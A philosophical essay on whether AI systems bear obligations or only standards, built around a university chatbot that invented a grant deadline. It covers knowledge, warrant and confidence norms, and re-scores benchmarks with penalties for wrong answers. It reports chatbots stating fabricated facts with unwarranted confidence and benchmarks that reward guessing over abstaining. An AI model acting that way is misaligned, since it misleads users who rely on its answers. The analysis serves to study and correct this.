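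Simion and Kelp explain why by separating two kinds of function. A design function is the effect that a thing's makers intended it to have, so even a failed invention has one. An etiological function, like the heart's, comes from past benefits. Cutting is a knife's function in both senses. The flawed screening program meets its design norms but violates its etiological norms, since programs of its kind continue to exist partly because they recognise tumours. Where the two conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological norms, on the grounds that these are the ones that make a thing do its job reliably.

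A system's obligations therefore depend on its function. A credit-scoring system may be obliged to explain its results, since people need to know why a bank refused them a mortgage. A screening program may have no such obligation if patients wouldn't understand the explanation.

Simion and Kelp mention that the human practice of telling one another things also malfunctions when speakers don't know that what they say is true. If a chatbot's function is to tell people things, the same reasoning suggests that the university's chatbot breached an obligation when it gave Ines the date of 15 March.

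### The GPS that nobody installed

In *The Trustworthiness of AI*, Choi denies that an obligation follows from a function. He imagines a bioengineer who creates a human being and shapes her mind so that she will devote her life to navigating vehicles. Her navigating also explains why she still exists, but she has no obligation to navigate. Choi asks why a GPS program should be any different.

Choi also looks for a premise that would get from the GPS's function to a duty to navigate well. If the GPS wanted to navigate well, it would be rational for it to do so, but that isn't an obligation. If it had a duty to preserve itself and could survive only by navigating, it would have a duty to navigate. But that duty of self-preservation would itself need explaining, and the argument wouldn't cover a device that goes on existing however badly it works. A third possibility is that using its main capacity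 well is a virtue in a GPS, as some philosophers think it is in people. Choi points out that Simion and Kelp can't say this, because they doubt that machines can have virtues.

Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that functions demand less than Choi supposes. A GPS that nobody installs in a car never guides anyone, but it hasn't violated an obligation. They write that "what ought to be the case" is that things fulfil their function when functioning normally in normal conditions. The uninstalled GPS isn't in normal conditions. A GPS in a car that nobody drives is in normal conditions, but it isn't functioning.

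The reply also covers a navigator who refuses to work, since she is like the GPS in the parked car. But suppose we change Choi's example so that she is at home, planning an imaginary journey for fun, and works out a terrible route. Her function may explain why this counts as bad navigating, but she had no duty to do better. She would have a duty if a driver were relying on her, but it would come from his reliance and her agreement to help. An ordinary passenger who agreed to read the map would have the same duty.

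The phrase "what ought to be the case" is also very close to what Sellars said of clock chimes, which have no duties. The tests that separate duties from grades give the same result for a working GPS that sends a driver into a dead end:

- **Whom the norm addresses.** "A GPS should give accurate routes" is useful advice for manufacturers and buyers. Nobody is telling the GPS what to do.
- **Ability.** The flawed screening program can't recognise common tumours, but on Simion and Kelp's account it is still supposed to. That fits a standard better than a duty.
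- **Following the norm.** The GPS compares possible routes and picks one, so the program does guide its output. But it doesn't consider whether its own navigating is good enough, or try to improve it for that reason.
- **Blame.** The driver can criticize the route and return the device to the shop. Resenting it would be a mistake.
- **Excuses.** An outdated map would explain the error, but the driver would respond by updating the map, not by forgiving the GPS.

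Functions justify more than predictions, which strengthens the case that machines have real obligations. In an example Kelp and Simion borrow from Hawley, John brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but they aren't entitled to them, so if he stops they can be disappointed but not betrayed. A driver, by contrast, is entitled to expect an accurate route from her GPS. Kelp and Simion conclude that if this kind of entitled expectation distinguishes trust from mere reliance, people can trust an AI system, and perhaps it can even betray them. They add that people say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck. Anyone who thinks only people can be trusted must explain why this ordinary way of talking is mistaken.

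An expectation can be more than a prediction even if the thing it concerns doesn't owe anybody anything. If a thermometer always reads two degrees too high, its owner can predict its readings perfectly and still complain that they are wrong. But she complains to the shop, because the shop owes her a thermometer that works.

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, thinks it would be uncharitable to press Simion and Kelp on whether machines can have obligations. He argues that a critic who denies that they can would also have to deny either that AI systems have etiological functions or that such functions generate norms. He finds talk of a machine's obligations no more objectionable than saying that a heart should pump blood.

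But someone can accept both of Carter's claims and still deny that machines have duties, since the norms that functions generate may be only standards of good working. The comparison with the heart supports this reading. If a chatbot has "obligations" only in the sense that a heart does, Simion and Kelp can still use the word, but failing to meet such an obligation won't give anyone a reason to blame the chatbot.

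Most of Kelp and Simion's account still holds if we replace "obligation" with "standard". The flawed program is still worse than one that finds the tumours, even though it works as designed. The change also makes it easier to answer another of Choi's objections, that a device with no obligation to navigate seems at least as trustworthy as one with that obligation if it navigates as dependably. Kelp and Simion reply that many philosophers think there is some obligation to perform even optional good acts. Where there is none, they say, the extra makes no difference to trustworthiness, just as a nursery isn't more trustworthy for giving children a sticker every Friday. If we only grade devices against a standard, we don't have to decide which good performances are obligatory, and a device that exceeds the standard is better.

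### Choosing the function to judge by

A function can give us a standard only once we know what the function is, and Carter's own objection starts from this point. He calls a function representational if it concerns getting something right about the world. Cancer-screening programs have a representational function, since their trainers score them on whether they identify tumours correctly. AlphaCode, which writes computer programs, doesn't, because its trainers scored it on producing useful code. YouTube's recommender system doesn't either, because its purpose is to keep people watching.

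Carter argues that this creates a dilemma. If only representational functions create the obligations that matter for trustworthiness, AlphaCode can't be trustworthy, however well it writes code. If other functions count too, the recommender is perfectly trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, even by showing them conspiracy theories.

Kelp and Simion accept that other functions count. They say the recommender may be trustworthy when it comes to keeping people watching, but not when it comes to preventing belief in conspiracy theories, because it has no such function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a killing when his boss orders it. Calling him a trustworthy gang member doesn't imply that the killing is good.

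This answer is reasonable if trustworthiness is a grade, because gangs can have standards for their members just as cooks have standards for knives. It is harder to accept if trustworthiness means fulfilling real duties, since it would then imply that the gang member has a duty to kill.

Whether a chatbot's reply counts as good depends on which function we judge it by. In 2023, Carter described ChatGPT as optimised for fluent conversation, and thought that its training favoured fluency over accuracy where the two conflicted. By that standard, the reply to Ines was excellent, because it was clear, grammatical and exactly what she had asked for. It counts as bad only if we judge it by a function that involves truth.

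The university could give the chatbot the function of informing students, since it put the chatbot on its website for that purpose. But this is a design function, and Simion and Kelp say that etiological norms override design norms. Suppose that chatbots survive mainly because people enjoy quick, confident answers. Their etiological function would then be to please people, and it would override the university's intention to inform them. The rule gave the right result for the screening program because the history of such programs set a better standard than the program's design, but here it would give the wrong result because the history would set a worse standard.

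Simion and Kelp could reply that people enjoy confident answers only because they think the answers are true, and would stop using chatbots that kept misleading them. That is plausible for people asking about grant deadlines, but less so for people who use a chatbot for company. It seems better to judge an answer by the purpose the system was offered for and the purpose the user consulted it for. In Ines's case, both purposes were to find out the deadline.

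Rune Nyrup, another critic, looks for the standard in social practices. As Kelp and Simion present his proposal, AI systems play roles like those of humans, and their obligations come from the norms that should govern the practices they take part in. These are roughly the norms that would best help a practice achieve its social function. The university's chatbot does part of the front desk's work, so we could judge it by the rules that make a front desk useful, including the rule against making up deadlines.

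Kelp and Simion object that machines have replaced workers in factories without becoming subject to moral norms. They also doubt that the proposal works for the recommender, which may perfectly perform its social role of recommending watchable videos while spreading conspiracy theories. They think moral norms apply to people's use of the recommender. Its effects may give us a reason to modify it or stop using it, but they don't make it untrustworthy at keeping people watching.

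Nyrup's proposal is more convincing about standards than about duties. When a ticket machine replaces a clerk, the price on the ticket still ought to be right, and for the same reason. But if the machine overcharges someone, the railway has to apologize and refund the money. So a machine that takes over the clerk's role can be held to the same standard while his duties pass to someone else.

Song (2023, *Network of AI and trustworthy*) thinks that trustworthiness does require goodwill, so she applies the term to a network that includes designers, companies and institutions as well as the technology. The technology has to be reliable, and the people involved have to be trustworthy. Ines would therefore ask both how often the chatbot's answers were right and whether the university cared enough to test it.

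Kelp and Simion answer that a network can treat some group unjustly even if everyone in it has perfect goodwill and every machine works reliably. Under Song's conditions, that group should trust the network anyway. This is a good objection to her conditions, but not to her decision to look for goodwill among people. Kelp and Simion's practical reason for wanting to call the technology itself trustworthy is that patients may refuse to rely on a diagnostic system they don't trust, even if it is better than a doctor. But showing those patients that the system meets a high standard would be enough to persuade them.

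### Chatbots as instruments

If a chatbot is subject to standards but not duties, perhaps we should think of it as an instrument. Ernest Sosa, quoted in Mallory's *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), describes an instrument's outputs as answers to questions. On his account, someone who puts a thermometer in a room asks it how warm the room is, and the thermometer is reliable to the extent that it would tend to answer such questions correctly. A thermometer can meet this standard without knowing anything, but one correct reading isn't enough, so a stuck thermometer fails even when it happens to show the right temperature.

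Mallory compares chatbots with instruments to solve a puzzle about meaning. Many theories of language imply that a chatbot's words are meaningless, because the system doesn't intend to communicate, doesn't follow conventions, or isn't connected in the right way to the things the words stand for. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" seems to learn something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) have since defended a version of the argument from intentions in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*.

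Mallory's solution is fictionalism, the view that the words are literally meaningless but have meaning in a game of make-believe. Users treat the text as a prop, as children treat a doll, and imagine that a character has said something. He applies this to ELIZA, an early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, thought people who confided in it, including his secretary, were deluded. Mallory suggests the secretary was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

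People can also use make-believe to learn facts. If Ines hears that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, she learns roughly where the town is without believing that Italy is a boot.

On Mallory's view, any duty to know would exist only within the fiction. Within the game, a helpful character told Ines the deadline without knowing it, and she could reproach him for that, but outside the game there is nobody to reproach. We can still grade whether playing the game tends to give students the right dates. We would then be grading what the text leads people to believe, since on this view the text itself is meaningless and can't be true or false.

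Ines may not have been imagining anything, since she wanted a date and took the reply at face value. Mallory allows that some users believe they are talking to someone, and he doesn't claim that every exchange with a chatbot is make-believe. But the instrument view doesn't depend on his fictionalism, because philosophers who think chatbots' sentences have ordinary meanings can judge their reliability in the same way.

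Mallory's simplest case is a pocket calculator. Nobody wrote its individual answers, but people can trust them because they systematically match the correct results. A language model is more complicated because people can use it to find out about different things. Mallory's examples include the patterns of words in a collection of texts and the world in which people wrote those texts. We therefore have to say what a model is supposed to measure before we ask whether it is accurate.

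Archaeologists face this question when they use generative AI to reconstruct destroyed artefacts. Khosrowi and Finn argue in *Can Generative AI Produce Novel Evidence?* that such outputs can at least be higher-order evidence, roughly evidence about other evidence. Similarly, the reply "15 March" might be decent evidence of when travel grants usually close, according to the texts the model was trained on, but it was poor evidence of when this grant closed.

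The table compares the university's chatbot with two familiar instruments.

| Feature | Thermometer | GPS | University chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Put it in melting ice and check that it reads 0 degrees | Compare its position with a known location | Compare its answers with checked answers, topic by topic |
| Range | Marked on the scale | The area its map covers | No visible limit |
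| Normal conditions | In contact with whatever it is measuring | Installed, switched on and receiving a signal | Unclear, but perhaps a question that its documents answer |
| Response to challenge | None | None, though it recalculates when the car leaves the route | May defend, explain or withdraw its answer |

The analogy has limits. If a thermometer is right at 0 and 100 degrees, it will probably be right at 50, because the same mechanism produces every reading. If the chatbot is right about the library's opening hours, Ines can infer little about its accuracy on grants, because it may have had a document about the hours but none about grants.

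A thermometer's reading also depends on the temperature and rises when the room gets warmer. If the university had moved the grant deadline to 8 April, the chatbot could still have given Ines the date 15 March, because nothing connected its answer to the real deadline. A calculator doesn't need such a connection, since sums don't change. The university can connect the chatbot's answer to the deadline by giving it a page with the date and making sure it uses the page. The chatbot is then more like an instrument for reading the university's documents.

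Many chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so two students might ask the same question and get different dates. In this respect a chatbot is like a measuring device whose readings vary by chance. If a thermometer's readings vary around the true temperature, its owner can average several of them, but averaging a chatbot's different dates would be pointless. Asking a chatbot the same question 20 times shows which answers it is likely to give, but all 20 could be the same wrong date.

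Chatbots also differ from instruments in how they should respond to disagreement. A thermometer that changed its reading because someone disagreed with it would be broken. A good chatbot should change its answer when shown that the official page contradicts it, but not when a user merely insists that it is wrong. We judge human advisers in this way too, so the standards for instruments aren't enough for chatbots. The additional standard can still be evaluative rather than prescriptive, because a system can respond well or badly to evidence whether or not it has a duty to respond well.

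### When a hallucination is a malfunction

Whether a hallucination is a malfunction depends on what the system is for. Pre-training adjusts a model according to how far its predictions differ from the real text, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) concludes that this disposes the model to produce probable continuations.

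A pre-trained model that completes a sentence about a grant deadline with the wrong date, "15 March", has still worked properly if that date was a likely continuation. True statements are often likely continuations, so the model will produce many of them. But where its training text repeats a popular myth, pre-training rewards the model for predicting the myth.

*Are language models rational?* (2024) similarly argues that pre-training alone doesn't make truth the standard of correctness for a model's internal states, though training on text that people selected for its truth might. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) reports Coelho Mollo and Millière's suggestion that fine-tuning could also do so. If developers train a model to favour outputs labelled as true, the model may acquire a function that concerns the world as well as text.

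Butlin and Viebahn's requirement that an asserter's outputs have descriptive functions draws the line in much the same place. *AI assertion* allows that a model may meet the requirement if developers have fine-tuned it for correctness or for "groundedness" (roughly, whether its sources support its statements). If such a model invented a deadline, it would fail by its own standard. Carter's description of ChatGPT as a system for fluent conversation therefore wouldn't fit a chatbot that developers had trained extensively for accuracy.

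*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* explains why fine-tuning on human ratings can make this difference. When raters reject an answer because it is inappropriate, its inappropriateness helps cause the change in the model. An answer's falsehood could also have this effect, but only where raters can check the facts, and they may be unable to check a grant deadline.

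Perhaps a model has the function of being right about some subjects and only of seeming right about others. Or perhaps this divides functions too finely, since developers want correct answers on every subject and the model may learn a general way of producing them. Either way, the developers' intention gives the model a design function of being correct, but it is uncertain how far training has given it a matching function.

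A system whose function is to state truths can state a falsehood without malfunctioning. On Simion and Kelp's account, a thing malfunctions when it doesn't work in the way that would reliably enough fulfil its function in normal conditions, which leaves room for occasional failures. A screening program may miss an unusually faint tumour while working as it should. A chatbot may also malfunction and still produce a true statement, for example if it ignores its documents and happens to guess the right deadline.

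If the university had given the chatbot a page with the date 1 March and it had answered "15 March", it would probably have been malfunctioning. If the page had contained the wrong date, the chatbot would have been working properly with bad information, and its answer wouldn't have been a hallucination, because it had a source. None of its documents actually gave a date, so one could say that Ines took the chatbot outside its normal conditions, as a driver might take a GPS beyond the edge of its map.

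But students are bound to ask questions that the university's documents don't answer, so those questions are part of the conditions in which the chatbot has to work. A well-made GPS shows an empty screen beyond the edge of its map rather than inventing roads. By the same standard, a chatbot that invents a deadline when it has no source is working badly.

The chatbot may nevertheless be working as its training left it, if that training rewarded plausible guesses. It would then be like the screening program that can't recognise common tumours, which works as designed but fails at what such programs are for. The university couldn't fix this fault by restarting the chatbot or replacing it with another copy of the same model. Adding the travel grant page would correct one answer, but the chatbot could still invent a date for the next grant whose page was missing.

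## What does a knowledge standard ask of a chatbot's answer?

Even if the norm of assertion is used only to evaluate a chatbot's answers, someone still has to decide what makes an answer good. The reply that misled Ines doesn't help much here, because it was false and unsupported, so it fails almost any standard. Three variations on her case are more useful. In each, she asks when applications for the travel grant close, and the chatbot states a date without hedging.

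- Lucky guess: none of the university's documents gives a date. The chatbot answers "15 March", and the deadline happens to be 15 March.
- Well-sourced error: the official page gives 15 March, which is a misprint for 1 March. The chatbot repeats what the page says.
- Reliable true answer: the official page correctly gives 1 March, and the chatbot reports it.

The table shows how five possible standards grade these answers.

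| Standard | Lucky guess | Well-sourced error | Reliable true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is true | Good | Bad | Good |
| The system knows the answer | Bad | Bad | Good, if the system can know things |
| The answer is fit to give the hearer knowledge | Bad | Bad, but disputable | Good |
| People can inspect the warrant for the answer | Bad | Good | Good |
| The answer's confidence matches its evidence | Bad | Good | Good |

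If chatbots have no beliefs, every answer fails the second standard. We could avoid this by using "know" in a weaker sense. A system might count as knowing the deadline if one of its internal states reliably tracks the deadline and it draws on that state when it answers. But a system could know the date in this sense and still give Ines a wrong one, for example because she insisted on it. The problem would then be with the answer, even though the system knew the date.

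The third standard avoids this difficulty by grading what the answer can do for Ines. It comes from Kelp and Simion's view that the function of assertion is to give hearers knowledge. How it grades the well-sourced error is disputable, because they ask what an assertion is disposed to do in normal conditions, and a misprinted page may not be normal. But a false answer can't give Ines knowledge of the deadline, so it seems better to grade the answer and the system separately and say that the chatbot worked well but gave a bad answer.

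### Why a lucky truth isn't enough

If a chatbot guesses a deadline and happens to be right, its answer meets a truth standard, which requires only that the date be correct. The answer fails a knowledge standard, which also depends on how the chatbot arrived at the date, because the chatbot was right by accident.

Why should Ines care, if she gets her application in on time either way? Plato raised the same puzzle in the *Meno*, where a guide who has only a true opinion about the road to Larissa gets travellers there as well as a guide who knows the road. Part of the answer is that Ines has to decide whether to rely on the date before she finds out whether it is true. To apply the truth standard at that point, she would already have to know the deadline, but she may be able to check whether the chatbot took the date from an official page.

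Many epistemologists use the idea of safety to explain why a belief that is true by luck isn't knowledge. Roughly, a belief is safe if the person couldn't easily have gone wrong by forming it in the same way. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock that happens to be right has a true belief that isn't safe. We can apply this idea to a chatbot without deciding whether it has beliefs. Its answer is safe if it would rarely give a false one when producing answers in the same way in similar circumstances.

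The easiest way to test whether a chatbot knew an answer or got it right by luck is to ask the same question again, since its answers can vary between attempts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. If one had been right, the other two would have shown that the model got it by luck.

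Agreement between repeated answers is only a rough sign that an answer is safe. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, though the right answer is 1. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, reliably gets such questions right because it first spells the word out letter by letter, and this method makes its answer safe.

Repetition is even less informative when testers reduce the randomness. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, generally uses a temperature of 0 to test models that don't reason before answering, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. At this setting a model picks the most likely continuation at each step, so it would give the same invented date nearly every time.

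A test for luck therefore has to vary the facts as well. A tester could give the chatbot a page with the date 1 March, change the date to 8 April, and then remove the page. A chatbot that is reading the page will change its answer to match, and a good chatbot will decline to answer once the page is gone. A chatbot that is guessing may answer "15 March" all three times.

### One chatbot, a thousand answers

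Suppose a university tests its chatbot by asking it for the deadlines of 100 grants, ten times each. The chatbot always gives a date and links to the official page whenever there is one.

| What the chatbot has to go on | Answers | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page with the right date (60 grants) | 600 | 590 | 10 |
| A page with a misprinted date (10 grants) | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| No page (30 grants) | 300 | 30 | 270 |
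| Total | 1,000 | 620 | 380 |

The truth standard is met by 620 answers, including 30 lucky guesses. Only the 590 true answers that came from a correct page meet the standard of fitness to give knowledge. If a page counts as sufficient warrant, 690 answers meet the warrant standard, which are those 590 plus the 100 that faithfully repeat a misprint. The ten answers in which the chatbot misread a correct page do not meet it.

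Suppose that 20 of the 30 lucky guesses concern two grants, and that the chatbot correctly answered "15 March" all ten times it was asked about each. A tester who looked only at these two grants would find the chatbot perfectly reliable. It was right 10% of the time across all the grants without a page, and 62% of the time across the whole test. So the same answer can look 100%, 62% or 10% reliable, depending on which other answers we group it with.

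Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it affects every theory that explains knowledge by reliability. For the chatbot, a reasonable solution is to group answers by how the system produced them. An answer produced without a page belongs with the others produced without one, so its reliability is 10%. But this requires knowing something about how the system works. When a model answers from its training instead of a document, nobody may be able to tell which answers it produced in the same way.

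Another difficulty is that the student's trust in the chatbot's answer can be unsafe even when the answer itself is safe. In an example that Alvin Goldman made famous, a man drives through a district full of barn façades and happens to look at the only real barn. He sees it clearly and correctly believes that it is a barn, but many philosophers deny that he knows this, because he would have believed the same of any of the façades. A student who asks about a grant with a correct page gets a safe answer, but she is in a similar position to the driver, because the chatbot would have answered just as confidently about a grant with no page.

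Philosophers disagree about whether the man knows that he is looking at a barn. If he doesn't, then the chatbot's invented answers also prevent students from gaining knowledge from its good ones, at least when they can't tell the two apart. The university could fix this without rewording the good answers, by making the chatbot decline to answer when it has no page to draw on.

### Warrant that people can inspect

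Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes a standard that would help students tell such answers apart. He calls it the Brouwerian assertibility constraint. It adapts the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer's view that a mathematical statement isn't true until someone has proved it. Under the constraint, an AI system in a high-stakes domain such as health or law may assert or deny a claim only if it can produce a certificate that people can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must answer "Undetermined".

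A certificate usually has two parts, one of which concerns the system's own calculations. Suppose a system may assert a claim only if its score for that claim is at least 0.8, and its best estimate of the score is 0.82. Many systems would treat that as enough, but Jülich requires proof that the score lies within certain limits. If the limits are 0.81 and 0.84, the system may assert the claim. If they are 0.75 and 0.88, it must answer "Undetermined", because the true score might be below the threshold. More calculation may narrow the limits enough to decide, but the system must still answer "Undetermined" if it runs out of time or computing power first.

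The other part concerns public evidence, such as an official record, along with proof of its source, what it applies to and how someone can challenge it. Looking up an authenticated record may not need the numerical part. For the grant deadline, a certificate could be the current official page, with its date and a way to report a mistake. Without such a page, the chatbot would return "Undetermined" with a code for the reason, such as a missing official document, and Ines would have known to ask the grants office.

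"Undetermined" means that the evidence available at the time doesn't entitle the system to give a verdict. It doesn't mean that there is no fact about the deadline, or that the system is only 50% sure of it. When the university publishes the page, the system becomes entitled to state the date, even though the deadline and the model haven't changed.

This is why Jülich's constraint allows the well-sourced error. The misprinted page may satisfy the university's evidential rules, and the chatbot is entitled to rely on it until someone corrects the record. Jülich accepts that his constraint is closer to norms of justification or warrant than to Williamson's knowledge norm, because it doesn't require the system to know anything. It allows the chatbot's error just as the justified-belief norm allows the error of the clerk who trusted a misprinted handbook.

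The constraint is also stricter than a knowledge standard in some cases. If a model reliably answers that Paris is the capital of France but can't produce a certificate, its answer can still give someone knowledge. In a domain that Jülich's rule covers, that answer would be "Undetermined". People learn a great deal from speakers who can't cite a source, so this would be an odd standard for assertion in general. It makes more sense for medical or legal answers, where a mistake can do serious harm and the person affected needs a way to contest it.

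The constraint is least precise for very large language models, which need it most. Jülich says that strict numerical limits become too wide to settle anything in these models, so he allows substitutes, including statistical guarantees and retrieved documents. But retrieving a document doesn't guarantee that the answer came from it. A chatbot could guess a date first and then find a page that agrees. Ines could still learn the deadline by opening the page, but she would be learning it from the university's page, not from the chatbot.

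Jülich also warns that a company could manipulate how often its system abstains by changing which questions it covers or what counts as a certificate. He therefore wants outsiders to be able to audit these choices.

### Confidence that matches the evidence

An answer can also mislead by its tone. *The Polite Liar* distinguishes a model's numerical confidence from how confident its words sound, two things people often confuse. A model is calibrated if its numerical confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 50 answers, and 35 of them are right. It is perfectly calibrated on these answers, but if it words every one as "The answer is X", users have no warning that any of them are doubtful.

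*The Polite Liar* therefore proposes grading answers by a confidence-evidence ratio:

> Φ = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from evidence

A ratio of about 1 means the wording fits the evidence, a ratio well above 1 means the answer sounds too confident, and a ratio well below 1 means it hedges too much. A model that met this standard would state without qualification that Paris is the capital of France, qualify an answer it was moderately sure of, and say so when it had no reliable information.

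The ratio handles hedged answers better than a simple truth standard does. If the chatbot had told Ines "Travel grants often close in mid-March, but I can't find a date for this one", she would have known to keep looking. A knowledge standard can give the same verdict differently. In that reply the chatbot states only that such grants often close in mid-March and that it can't find the date, and it might have adequate grounds for both.

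Measuring the ratio is harder. *The Polite Liar* suggests estimating evidential support from how closely an answer matches reliable sources or how close it is to the model's training data. The second measure could give the wrong result in the case that matters here. If many travel grants close on 15 March, "The deadline for the travel grant is 15 March" might be very close to the training data, but that closeness would not be evidence about this grant. *The Polite Liar* concedes that nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to measure support, and presents the ratio as an ideal for training to aim at.

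The ratio also has to apply to each answer separately, because averages can hide errors. If a model answers one question with a confidence of 0.9 and evidence of 0.1, and another with a confidence of 0.1 and evidence of 0.9, average confidence and average evidence are both 0.5. The ratio over the two answers is then 1, although the first is worded too confidently and the second too cautiously.

Of the five standards, the one requiring an answer to be fit to give the hearer knowledge comes closest to what Ines wanted from the chatbot. The warrant and confidence standards are still useful because people can check whether an answer meets them before they know whether it is true. A linked page and an honest hedge are signs that an answer deserves trust, though neither guarantees it.

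### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace the habit of guessing to both stages of training. They prove that pre-training leads to errors even if the training text contains none.

Their proof compares writing sentences with the simpler task of sorting them into valid ones and errors. A model that writes can also sort, since we can count a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above some cut-off. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly:

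> error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid sentences, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, which pre-training tends to keep small. For any one person's birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is tiny. If nothing in the training text helps the model tell right dates from wrong ones, it will misclassify about half the sentences in a test that mixes valid sentences and errors equally. Twice one half is 1, so the minimum error rate when the model writes is close to 100%.

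A more specific result is that a pre-trained model's error rate on facts such as birthdays should be at least about the share of those facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A grant deadline at one university is also the kind of fact that appears only once. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) had argued for this result earlier, in a setting without questions or the option of saying "I don't know".

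The proof doesn't make hallucinations inevitable in finished products. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could combine a calculator with a list of questions and answers, respond "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. But a program that responded "I don't know" to every question wouldn't hallucinate either, and it would pass a standard that only grades the answers a system gives, so a useful score also has to reward good answers.

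Fine-tuning could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most tests measure accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. If asked for someone's birthday, a model that picks a date at random has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave some, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

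The university in the invented example would face the same problem. If its chatbot declined to answer whenever it had no page, the number of false answers would fall from 380 to 110. But the chatbot would lose its 30 lucky guesses, so its accuracy would fall from 62% to 59%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would think the change had made the chatbot worse.

### A score that makes guessing costly

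Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. Under their scoring, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The paper prints the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) At a threshold of 0 there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

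To see why this works, let p be the chance that the model's answer is right. The expected score for answering is

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores 0, so answering pays only if this expression is greater than 0. Multiplying it by 1 − t, which is positive, gives

> p(1 − t) − t(1 − p) > 0

This expands to p − pt − t + pt > 0, which simplifies to p > t. So a model should answer exactly when its chance of being right is above the threshold.

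With t at 0.75, the invented chatbot scores 620 − 3 × 380 = −520 if it always answers and 590 − 3 × 110 = 260 if it declines whenever it has no page. The new score ranks the cautious version higher, as the university should.

School exams have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the threshold. Otherwise a model cannot adjust its caution to the test, and one that does well at one threshold may do badly at another. They also want these penalties in the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test for hallucinations does little good if every major test rewards guessing. Ideally, the penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, but a general test cannot do this because a wrong answer does little harm in a pub quiz, while in Ines's case it led to the loss of her grant.

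### Re-scoring real models

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, an article that accompanies the paper, gives results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%, so o4-mini scored higher on accuracy alone.

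A more recent test, AA-Omniscience, covers specialist subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis released version 1.1 in October 2026. The test's net score, which ranges from −100 to 100, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the score that Kalai and colleagues propose, with t set to 0.5. At the start of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the standings in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

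Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score of 46 means it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's results imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only about 5% wrongly. The table gives new scores for these models and the two from OpenAI, in points per 100 questions.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Neither | Score at t = 0.5 | Score at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
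| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 | −56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 68% | about 22% | about 10% | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | about 59% | about 5% | about 37% | 54 | about 45 |

The penalty reverses the ranking in both pairs. o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini only if the threshold is below about 4%, so almost any penalty for wrong answers puts the newer model ahead. Fable 5.1 beats Carbon if the threshold is below about 35%. Someone who can easily check the answers might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, because it gets more of them right.

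Both SimpleQA scores at t = 0.75 are below the 0 a model would get by refusing every question. A model scores above 0 only if the share of its answers that are right is above the threshold. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right in 22 of every 48 answers, or 46%, so at any higher threshold it would score better by refusing every question. Fable 5.1 was right in about 76% of the answers that were clearly right or wrong, which is so close to 0.75 that rounding error could put it below the threshold.

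Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. When Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above 0, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported, and the best scored 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led in the spring of 2026 with 33. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy then, 57%, but its net score was only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Later that year GPT-6 Astra reached 44 in the last standings Artificial Analysis published for the original version of the test.

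Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so we can't compare Carbon's 54 directly with earlier results. But the change makes it unlikely that easier questions alone explain the improvement.

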